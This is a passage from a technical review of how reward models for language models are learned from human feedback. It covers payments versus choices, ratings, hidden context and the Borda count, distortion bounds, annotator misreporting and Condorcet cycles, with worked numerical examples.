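With enough data, this finds the most preferred model, provided w equals the difference in reward. That requires a dollar to be worth the same to the labeller whatever the improvement costs.

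The researchers collected these payments for over 25,000 pairs of responses and released them as a dataset, CardinalPrefs. They hired five labellers and assigned one to each pair in the training data. Labellers reported that stating a payment added roughly 6 to 10% to the time for each item. The values look sensible in the paper's examples. In a pair valued at 6.34, the better response explains common data structures and the worse one is only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair valued at 0.13, both responses explain the phrase "nuclear family", one a little more fully.

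The researchers then trained one model on the choices with DPO and another on the payments with a cardinal version of DPO. On held-out payments, the cardinal model's squared error was 55.92% lower than the DPO model's. They take this as evidence that payments carry information about strength of preference that a Bradley-Terry fit to choices misses. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the cardinal model was trained on this measure and the DPO model was not trained on payments at all. The DPO model could also get the relative sizes of the gaps right and still score badly because its overall scale was wrong.

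An earlier experiment shows how much it can matter whether a preference model is trained and evaluated on the same kind of feedback. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, trained one model on ratings from 1 to 7 and another on choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. They measured how often the picks beat a reference model's responses. When human judges compared the responses directly, the model trained on choices improved this win rate by 11.2 percentage points over picking at random, and the model trained on ratings improved it by 5.3 points. When the judges gave ratings instead, the model trained on choices improved it by 4.3 points and the model trained on ratings by 5.

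Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the payments are more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution, and count this against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in a choice, not for how the gaps vary from one pair to another, so the bunching is weak evidence against it.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment that resembles the medical example. Labellers saw two models that differed on three prompts, gave choices and payments for each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the payments favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 trials, compared with 83.29% for training on the choices. In 91.67% of the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the payments led to a model the labeller liked at least as much as the alternative, compared with 33.33% for the choices. The labeller's overall preference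 is neither a payment nor a choice between responses, so using it as the test favours neither method by construction. However, the researchers piloted several versions of the set-up and expanded the one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the advantage of payments.

Two further experiments trained real language models. In the first, an existing preference model played the part of the human and supplied exact gaps. Training on the gaps earned 50% more reward than training on the choices, which shows how useful perfect information about strength would be. The second used the human payments in CardinalPrefs:

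| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response the labeller preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

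As the theory predicts, training on payments gives up some style to get more of the substance right. The differences are small, though, and most of the percentages are close to chance. They also depend heavily on how strongly training penalises drift from the starting model. The cardinal model's payment-weighted figure rose to 75.6% with a weaker penalty and fell to 28.2% with a stronger one, though it stayed above the ordinal model's in both cases.

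The payments themselves are also open to doubt, partly because no money changed hands. Whitfill and Slocum cite economics research finding that stated and real payments are broadly similar, but their labellers were pricing answers to other people's questions, and someone who will never act on the medical advice may not price it as the patient would. Five dollars is also a larger sacrifice for a student than for a surgeon. The researchers divide each labeller's payments by their standard deviation, which removes differences in how freely people use large numbers, but also any real differences in how much they care. On a small set of shared items, the labellers agreed with each other only about 67% of the time.

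### Ratings and choices

A simpler way to get numbers is to ask for marks out of five or ten. Whitfill and Slocum object that such marks aren't truly cardinal, because a response with five marks isn't five times as good as a response with one. A short scale also can't represent their example, in which the medical correction would need 500 marks if the spelling correction were worth one.

Recent studies mostly confirm Christiano and colleagues' early finding that people are more consistent when they compare items than when they rate them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five experts for each type of painting. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between the experts was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for those built from ratings. Comparisons still produced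 higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

The difference was much larger in law. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, had an AI model write documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers then either scored the documents against a detailed list of criteria or chose the better of two. The order based on their choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the scores, and choosing took less than half as long as scoring. Much of that gap in correlation comes from combining many judgements. Taken one at a time, the choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and the scores 54.2%.

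Both studies test whether people get the order right, not whether they can report the size of a difference. This gives comparisons an advantage, because people making them only have to judge order. To measure how large the differences were, Zhao and colleagues still needed the ratings. They tied the comparisons to the five-point scale using paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on. Two different ways of turning comparisons into scores differed by 0.157 points on average with these anchors and by 0.282 without them.

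The two kinds of judgement can also conflict. Bansal and colleagues collected human ratings and choices for the same 500 pairs and found that the two matched on only 40.6% of them. Most of the mismatches were pairs where one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The two methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. Some of this conflict comes from annotators disagreeing with each other, which they often did even when they used the same method. In aggregate the two methods can agree quite well. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 between experts' direct scores for a set of texts and Bradley-Terry scores fitted to human comparisons of them.

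AI models that judge responses, a common substitute for human labellers, have similar problems. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes AI judges that prefer the response they scored lower, and attributes this mainly to five-point scales that are too coarse to separate similar responses. But forcing a judge to choose can also produce a winner when the responses hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges gave competing responses scores that differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. The judges still picked winners when asked to compare, and often changed their choice when asked again. People also have trouble with close comparisons. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that human judgements were inconsistent for about a third of pairs on complex tasks.

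It therefore makes sense to collect both ratings and choices. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did so for the same data in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared preference models trained on each, and then combined the two approaches. The combined model ranked first among more than 140 on RewardBench, which tests whether preference models pick the better response.

### Inferring strength from other signals

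Kaufmann and colleagues try to recover preference strength without asking annotators for a number. Their method, ResponseRank, uses any signal that tends to rise or fall with strength, such as how quickly someone chose or how many annotators agreed. It ranks comparisons by this signal, then trains the preference model to give larger score gaps to those ranked higher. Because some annotators are faster than others, it can rank each annotator's comparisons separately and use only their order. For a comparison without a signal, the training loss reduces to the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

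In theory, if people could reliably rank differences in reward, for instance by judging that the medical correction matters more than the spelling correction, a rich enough set of these rankings would determine the reward function up to its zero point and unit. In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched an ordinary preference model while using 61 to 83% of the data.

The results on human data depend on the signal used for sorting. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. Sorting by agreement between the annotators raised accuracy on the newer RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. Sorting by the annotators' stated preference strength (slight or clear) raised it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Sorting by response time didn't help, possibly because the annotators were also answering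 other questions during the timed period.

Agreement between the four annotators helped, but it doesn't solve the medical example because it is still a choice frequency. Four people who all notice a spelling mistake agree about it as completely as they agree about a dangerous error. Stated strength could distinguish the two, but it barely helped. RewardBench 2 also tests only whether a model picks the better response, so it can't show directly whether the model has learned the sizes of the gaps.

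Stated strength does carry some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". The sample was small, with only 75 comparisons. Khorasani and colleagues build such labels into DPO by requiring a larger gap for a stronger preference. They also estimate the noise for each prompt and correct for response length. With all three changes, their model beat one trained by ordinary DPO in 68% of comparisons on 400 prompts, as judged by another preference model. By default they treat the steps between strength labels as equal for convenience, although "much better" has no fixed size.

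Comparing responses to different prompts may help too. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that preference models trained on such comparisons outperformed those trained on comparisons within prompts. In the medical example, people might rank the dangerous answer below both of the misspelt ones. If they also consider the correct answers to all three prompts equally good, then correcting the medical error must be a larger improvement than correcting either spelling mistake. The ranking still wouldn't show that it is a larger improvement than correcting both.

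Response times may be more useful than the MultiPref result suggests. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true size of each gap was known. The choices carried almost no information about that size (0.0001 bits each), but the response times carried 0.035 bits, and the average time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. However, this was a test of eyesight, in which larger gaps are also easier to see. In text, a more important difference can be harder to see, and people would probably decide faster about an obvious spelling mistake than about a subtle error in a dose.

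## A college admissions assistant whose two groups of users get one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate hidden context with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find more helpful. Some comparisons pair a response about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, with one about something else. Most customers have high incomes and prefer the other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users are slightly better off, but the students who needed the grant to afford college may never hear about it.

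Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and each loses 1 from reading about the grant, while each of the other 20% gains 10. The average reward of including the information is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But if every user chooses the response worth more to them, the response that mentions the grant wins only 20% of its comparisons. The fitted gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and training pushes the chatbot to leave the grant out.

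Now suppose school counsellors already tell low-income students about the grant, so each of them gains only 1 from reading about it again. The average falls to 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, and the chatbot should leave the information out. But nobody's choices have changed, so the grant response still wins 20% of the time and the fitted gap is still −1.39.

### Why comparisons can't reveal the average

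A method that always draws the same conclusion from the same data must be wrong about one of these two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a pair of this kind to prove that every fixed method for turning unlabelled comparisons into scores fails for some population, in that it ranks the outcomes in a different order from their average rewards. This holds however many comparisons the method is given. So the data can fail to determine even which of two outcomes is better on average.

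Here the strength of a preference matters even for a single pair of responses to one prompt, because the developer has to trade one group of users against another. In the medical example, it mattered only because the model had to make trade-offs between prompts.

The proof assumes that people choose without error. Bradley-Terry errors can reveal the size of one person's reward gaps, but they don't solve the problem. If both groups make these errors, the high-income users pick the grant response 27% of the time and the low-income users almost always, which gives 41.5% overall. A population in which every user loses 0.34 from the information would also pick the grant response 41.5% of the time. Yet the average change in reward is +1.2 in the first population and −0.34 in the second.

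Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the problem to the shape of the curve that links rewards to choices. If each person's chance of choosing A over B were 1/2 plus a fixed multiple of their reward gap, the average chance would be 1/2 plus the same multiple of the average gap, so unlabelled choices would reveal the average gap. But the logistic curve flattens out as the gap grows. A low-income student who gains 10 picks the grant response 99.995% of the time, so a gain of 100 would barely change the data. No curve can stay straight forever, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove the impossibility for any continuous model of choice, provided there are at least two outcomes and two types.

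As mentioned earlier, regression on unlabelled values does converge to the average. If users report how much they gain or lose, it looks for the number s that minimises

0.8 × (s + 1)² + 0.2 × (s − 10)².

The minimum is at s = 1.2, which is exactly the average. If the low-income students gain 1 instead of 10, it moves to −0.6. But this average is only meaningful if a 10 from one user means ten times as much as a 1 from another, and the earlier evidence on ratings and payments gives little reason to assume that.

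Shirali and colleagues argue for targeting the average because comparisons don't determine the constant in each type's rewards. Suppose a developer instead wanted to maximise the reward of the worst-off type. Adding 5 to all of one type's rewards changes none of its choices but can change which type counts as worst off, so the goal depends on something that can't be learned from the data. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards avoids this problem, and the average is the weighted sum that counts everyone equally. They also say that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

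### The fitted score follows the Borda count

With two responses, the fitted score is higher for the one the majority chooses. A short derivation shows why the score follows the Borda count when there are more than two.

Let D(z) be the share of response z among the responses the developer draws for comparison, and let P(y, z) be the proportion of people, over all types, who choose y over z. Give each response its own score and fit the scores to unlimited data. At the minimum, a small change to r(y) can't reduce the average loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. This gives

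Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y, z),

where both sums run over all responses z. The right-hand side is the Borda count of y, with each rival weighted by its share of the draws. The left-hand side is the same average as the fitted scores predict it. The fit therefore gets each response's overall win rate right, even if it gets the win rates against particular rivals wrong.

Let f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every response, and it rises with t because the logistic function does. The Borda count of y equals f(r(y)), so a response with a higher Borda count also has a higher score.

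Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to hidden context. The equation describes an ideal case in which each score can vary freely, whereas a real preference model computes all its scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

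Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three outcomes in which people always choose whichever is worth more to them:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Reward for 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Reward for 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average reward | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. Unlike in the grant example, each majority favours the outcome with the higher average. But the fitted scores are about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because it beats C so often. These win rates are almost the same as in Xing's example, where everyone shared one reward function but noticed some differences more easily than others, so we can't tell from the comparisons alone whether people disagree or are overlooking differences.

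Another result in the same paper explains what happens to A's large reward. The Borda count replaces each person's reward for an outcome with that outcome's rank, which is the share of all outcomes the person considers worse (with ties counting half), and then averages the ranks. For 60% of people, A's reward of 10 puts it in first place, but a reward of 3.1 would have done the same. The size of the low-income students' gain of 10 is lost in the same way.

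The order of the scores matches the order of the average rewards if everyone has the same reward function and chooses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the orders also match when hidden context adds random variation to each outcome's reward, provided the variation is independent between outcomes, has the same distribution for all of them, and meets a technical condition that normal and uniform distributions satisfy. This is a reasonable description of one person making random errors of judgement but a poor description of people with different needs, because the value of reading about the grant depends heavily on the reader's income, while the value of advice on writing an essay may hardly depend on it.

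They tested the theory in a simulation where the condition fails. The outcomes were the numbers a from 0 to 1. An outcome below 0.8 was worth a to everyone. An outcome of 0.8 or more was worth either 2a or nothing, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. The average reward is therefore a for every outcome, so the best outcome is 1.

The Borda count is easy to work out. An outcome below 0.8 always beats the smaller numbers, and it beats the outcomes above 0.8 half of the time, so its count is a + 0.1. An outcome above 0.8 beats all of the lower numbers half of the time and loses to nearly all of them otherwise, so its count is only 0.5a + 0.05. The count climbs to 0.9 just below 0.8, drops to 0.45, and then recovers to 0.55 at the very top. The best outcome on average thus ties with the outcome 0.45, which is worth less than half as much. The scores that ordinary preference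 learning produced followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average as predicted. (A variant that learns a spread of possible scores for each outcome correctly showed a wide spread above 0.8.)

### How the choice of comparisons affects the winner

D(z) appears in the definition of the Borda count, but it has nothing to do with what people value. It depends on which responses the developer happened to show them. Shirali and colleagues construct an example in which a small change to it reverses the result. Half of the people are of each type, and they choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts:

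| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The second response has the highest average. It also beats the first, but only 50.2% of the time, because each type strongly prefers its own favourite. The first response beats the third 57.5% of the time, while the second beats the third 52% of the time. So the first response's score rises relative to the second's as the third appears more often in the data. When the first two appear equally often, the second scores highest if the third makes up 2% of the responses drawn, and the first scores highest if the third makes up 4%. Collecting more data with the same mixture won't change this, since the derivation already assumes an unlimited amount.

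The example depends on a near-tie between the top two responses, but they still differ by 0.5 in average reward, and nobody's values change when the third response becomes more common. Noisier choices can even improve the result. If the developer draws all three responses equally often, the fit ranks the first response highest, but if people's choices depend only half as strongly on the gaps in reward, it ranks the second highest. Smaller effective gaps keep the choice probabilities closer to the middle of the logistic curve, where it is nearly straight.

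A developer could change the mixture by accident. Language models often produce the same answer in many wordings, and Halpern and colleagues point out that a large number of near-copies can change the scores of other responses. If the model that generates the candidates often paraphrases the third response, that response's share rises, which is the change that reverses the top two. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how to measure closeness.

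The other example from Shirali and colleagues concerns summaries. Three equally common types have these rewards:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but gets the highest score. Two of the three types prefer it to the short summary, and two of the three prefer it to the long one. With Bradley-Terry noise, it wins just 50.3% of its comparisons with each rival. Without noise, it would win 67%. Whether such a small lead matters depends on how hard the developer trains against the scores, because strong optimisation can turn a small gap into a large shift in what the model writes.

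They also trained small policies with DPO in a simulation with 40 possible responses arranged in a circle. Each of three user types had its own favourite response, and its reward fell steadily with distance from it. The policy with the highest average reward chose responses near the two outer favourites, whereas the DPO policy preferred the middle one. A more realistic test used a language model and simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary preference model trained on the pooled choices agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and a DPO policy agreed on 67.4%. Some of those errors would have occurred even if all users had wanted the same thing.

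Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to test whether such reversals could occur with real opinions. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers divided the respondents into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people with neither leaning (7%), and estimated each group's reward for each option from how often its members chose it. The average reward ranks D first, but the Borda count ranks C first, even though C is only the second or third choice of every group. Moving 20% of the draws between options is enough to change the Borda winner.

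The researchers picked this question as an illustration, but they also checked 1,519 questions from 19 surveys. Changing the mixture of comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them (20%) and the top choice for 136 (9%). In half of the 306 cases, the developer would have to move less than 23% of the draws. The rewards are estimates based on an assumed model of choice, and picking a survey answer differs from judging a chatbot. The figures show how often two ways of combining opinions can give different results on realistic numbers, but they don't measure harm.

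### How much average reward the fit can lose

Researchers in voting theory measure this kind of loss by a method's distortion. They divide the highest average reward that any outcome offers by the average reward of the outcome the method picks, and the distortion is the largest value this ratio can take in any population. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is ever lost, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the average reward they could have had.

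Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, brought the idea to preference models. They scale everyone's rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let each person choose A over B with probability σ(k × gap), where a larger k means more reliable choices. If people pick the worst possible outcome over the best possible one 1% of the time, then k = ln 99, or about 4.60. They prove that when each person contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

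(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ),

which is 2.34 at this level of noise.

Their proof uses a population much like the admissions assistant's. Suppose 19% of people value one special outcome at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 81% value the special outcome at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority picks the special outcome 99% of the time and the majority picks it 39% of the time, which comes to 50% overall. Every other comparison also splits evenly because both groups are indifferent, so the data don't reveal which outcome is special. If there are many outcomes, a guess will almost always be wrong. The special outcome has an average reward of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, a ratio of about 2.3. Reducing the majority's 0.1 towards zero, and shrinking the minority to keep the overall split at 50%, raises the ratio to 2.34.

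The Borda count can do worse than this, but Gölz and colleagues proved that its distortion is at most 5.50 at the same level of noise. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered this bound to 4.69, twice the unavoidable loss. The improvement is larger when choices are more reliable, because the new bound grows in proportion to k and the old one in proportion to k². The new bound can't be lowered much further for large k, because the Borda count's distortion reaches about k. A method that optimises win rates directly, without fitting scores, achieves the best possible figure of 2.34.

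The new bound holds for any number of outcomes and any mixture of comparisons, even though the Borda count has no finite bound when people choose without error. Without error, a majority that barely prefers one response votes for it as consistently as a majority that needs it. Noise helps by weakening the majorities that hardly care. If the high-income users lost almost nothing from reading about the grant, their choices would be close to coin flips, and the low-income students' firm choices would show up in the total. Alipour and Goyal present their result as support for Borda-style methods. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, does much worse in their model.

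These bounds assume that the policy can move to the winning outcome. The usual penalty on drift from a starting model can make the loss much larger. Suppose 4% of people value B at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 96% value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0. With k = 4.60, B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so B gets a higher score than A if nearly all comparisons involve C. This would be harmless if the policy could produce C, which scores far above both. But if the starting model almost never produces C, the penalty keeps the policy mostly to A and B, and training favours B. A has an average reward of 0.21 and B has 0.04, so the policy loses a factor of more than five. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss in such cases can grow exponentially with k, and that it has no limit if the developer draws the two responses in a pair together instead of independently.

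The example works only if most of the comparisons are about something the model rarely writes. This is less of a worry when a developer collects comparisons of the model's own responses, though Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the mix of responses compared matches the mix the model writes. They raise a similar concern about the rankings on Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairs are not independent draws.

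Worst-case figures are of little use for judging ordinary populations. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured losses using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison, trained policies on the comparisons, and used held-out ratings to calculate what each policy was worth to six overlapping groups. A single policy for everyone, trained on win rates, had an average distortion of 1.28 in whichever group did worst. The figure was 1.08 for a policy that was given each person's group memberships. The simulated people chose without error, and theory offers no guarantee in that case. With noise added (k = 4), the second policy's figure was 1.09, compared with a guarantee of 2.07.

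The coffee experiment was an easy test, because serving a coffee at random gave a distortion of only 1.12. It also didn't include an ordinary preference model. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if a system knows which groups each user belongs to, one policy can achieve the best possible bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. In the admissions example, knowing users' groups lets the assistant give the grant information only to low-income students, which has an average reward of 2, compared with 1.2 for giving it to everyone.

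### Exaggeration, misreporting and the case for the Borda count

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators have the same incentive. Suppose the admissions company compares three kinds of content. This time 60% of users like essay advice best, then the grant, then college sports news. The other 40% put the grant first, then essay advice, then sports. If everyone answers honestly, essay advice wins 60% of comparisons with the grant and all comparisons with sports, an average of 80%. The grant averages 70%.

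Now the 40% start claiming to prefer sports news to essay advice. Essay advice then wins only 60% of its comparisons with sports news, which lowers its average to 60%. The grant's average is still 70%, so it gets the highest score. The minority has got what it wanted without changing any of its answers about the grant, so someone who looked only at comparisons involving the grant would notice nothing odd.

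*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that contributors who understand the rule can also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to submit. In the example with the third response, someone who liked the first response could submit more comparisons involving the third. Paid annotators rarely have a stake in the outcome, but customers whose feedback trains the product they use might.

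Stated values are even easier to manipulate. If low-income students gain only 1 from the grant information but claim to gain 10, the regression result rises from the correct −0.6 to +1.2. Claiming 1,000 would raise it further. Under the Borda count, exaggerating the strength of a preference has no effect, because an outcome can't rank higher than first.

This is also the best argument for the Borda count when everyone is honest. Suppose 1% of users would gain 200 from hearing the chatbot insult other applicants, and everyone else would lose 1. The average reward is 0.01 × 200 − 0.99 × 1 = +1.01, so a developer who maximised the average would add the insults. The fitted score ranks the insults far below no insults, with a gap of −4.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, even though in their example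 the extreme preference is the one that deserves attention. With ranks, the developer also doesn't have to decide whether one person's 10 is worth ten times another person's 1.

Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count rewards breadth of acceptability. It tends to select a compromise that no large group strongly objects to, and it marks down responses that divide people. Many developers would want this for a chatbot that must give everyone the same answer on a contentious subject. The standard criticism is that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones, as it did when the medium-length summary came first even though nobody thought it was very good.

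## Three groups whose majority choices form a cycle

In the admissions example, the fitted score at least agreed with the majority about which response was better. Sometimes no score can do even that. Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a question about the fall of Rome, and its users fall into three groups of equal size:

| | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | A | B | C |
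| Second group | B | C | A |
| Third group | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Every user has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who formalised it in 1785. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

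A score that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, and two thirds of the users disagree with that. Each answer wins 67% of its comparisons with one rival and 33% with the other, so all three have a Borda count of 50%. If every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.69, the same as guessing, whereas predicting the true rates would give 0.64. A developer looking at the scores would think that users don't care which answer they get, although every user has a favourite.

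One person's choices can form the same cycle. *ELSPR* (2025), which studies AI models that judge answers, describes a response that is the most rigorous, moderately vivid and least rich. If that response is A and the rows of the table are rankings by rigour, richness and vividness, someone who picks whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria will choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

If the developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, as Halpern and colleagues say many do, this person and the three groups produce identical data. The developer could tell them apart from the full choice rates, because the person chooses A over B every time and the groups do so only 67% of the time. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so if everyone has a ranking, the three rates can't add up to more than 200%. The groups'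 rates add up to exactly 200% and the person's to 300%. But if the person judges each pair by one criterion picked at random, all three rates fall to 67%, and the developer can't tell from any number of comparisons whether one person or three groups made them.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when there are no ties, a score that agrees with every majority choice exists exactly when there are no cycles. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

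### The loop test

Getting every majority right is a weak requirement, because the Bradley-Terry model also predicts how large each majority is. Under that model, the odds of choosing A over B, P/(1 − P), equal exp(r(A) − r(B)). If we multiply the odds around a loop, the scores cancel:

odds(A over B) × odds(B over C) × odds(C over A) = exp(0) = 1.

Each of the odds in the cycle is 2, so their product is 8. The test also works in reverse. If every pair has been compared and the product around every loop is 1, we can reproduce all the choice rates by setting A's score to zero and every other response's score to the logarithm of its odds against A.

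A mixture of two Bradley-Terry types can fail this test without any cycle. Suppose half of the users value A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. The first type chooses A over B 88% of the time and the second type 50%, which gives 69% overall. B beats C at the same rate, and A beats C 74% of the time. The odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 2.23, 2.23 and 1/2.86, and their product is 1.74. The best-fitting scores are 0.63, 0 and −0.63, which put the answers in the right order but predict 65% for the two closer pairs and 78% for A over C.

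These rates wouldn't prove that there are two types. One type with values 4, 2 and 0 would produce them too, if people answered at random half of the time. A different curve linking scores to choices could also fit them exactly. Any curve that rises with the gap in score must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity: if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two pairs. The mixture passes, since 74% is more than 69%. The example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which 60% of people valued A at 10, does not:

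| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Product of odds | What can fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of users indifferent | 69% | 69% | 74% | 1.7 | Scores, with a different curve |
| 60% value A at 10 | 60% | 90% | 60% | 9 | Only an order |
| Three equal groups | 67% | 67% | 33% | 8 | Not even an order |

The product is larger in the middle row than in the cycle, even though the middle row's majorities are consistent. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, explain how this can happen by splitting the pattern of wins into a part that scores can account for and a circular part. A lack of fit in their test means that the circular part isn't zero, but the majorities form a cycle only if that part outweighs the other.

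### What training returns when no score fits

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that true scores exist. Each record contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. What the records encode about preference is, for each pair that appears, the share of comparisons that each response won. Scores can represent these shares exactly when every response y has a positive number h(y) such that

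(how often y beat z) / (how often z beat y) = h(y) / h(z).

The score is then the logarithm of h(y), and the loop test follows because the h's cancel around a loop.

A single score always fits if the developer draws the chosen and rejected responses independently from two piles. The score of a response is then the natural logarithm of the ratio of its share of the chosen pile to its share of the rejected pile. A response that makes up 60% of the chosen pile and 20% of the rejected pile scores ln 3, or 1.10. Developers sometimes build comparisons this way, with one generator for good responses and another for bad ones. A perfect fit to such data is therefore no evidence about whether people share one reward function. If someone instead writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues take that as a warning that a single score may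 not fit.

When no score fits the true choice rates exactly, training returns the closest fit that the model can represent. The Bradley-Terry loss provably equals a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice rates, averaged over the pairs in the data. This divergence is zero when the rates match and grows as they move apart. Pairs that appear more often count for more in the average.

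The nearest fit therefore depends on which pairs the developer chooses to compare. Suppose nobody compares C with A. The data then show only that A beats B and B beats C, each 67% of the time, and scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 fit perfectly. The model predicts that A will beat C 80% of the time, but A would actually win 33% of the time. If the missing pair is A and B, B comes first, and if it is B and C, C comes first. Data with only one pair of responses per prompt contain no loops within a prompt, so this kind of failure can't show up in them.

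Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data. They took choice rates that fitted a set of scores and altered them so that no scores fitted, while keeping the closest-fitting scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, training came close to those scores in both cases. The predicted choice rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original data and 6.6 points for the altered data. More comparisons would reduce the sampling error, but not the error that arises because no scores fit the altered rates.

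The choice of pairs also matters on real data. The researchers trained small scoring layers on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them all on one of the four, UltraFeedback, with labels from another preference model. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82% accuracy and training on SHP gave 78%. Two datasets that emphasise safety gave 74% and 75%, even though their gaps between scores were larger than SHP's. The researchers attribute this to coverage, since comparisons about safety give little information about many of the differences between ordinary responses.

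### When the objectives are known

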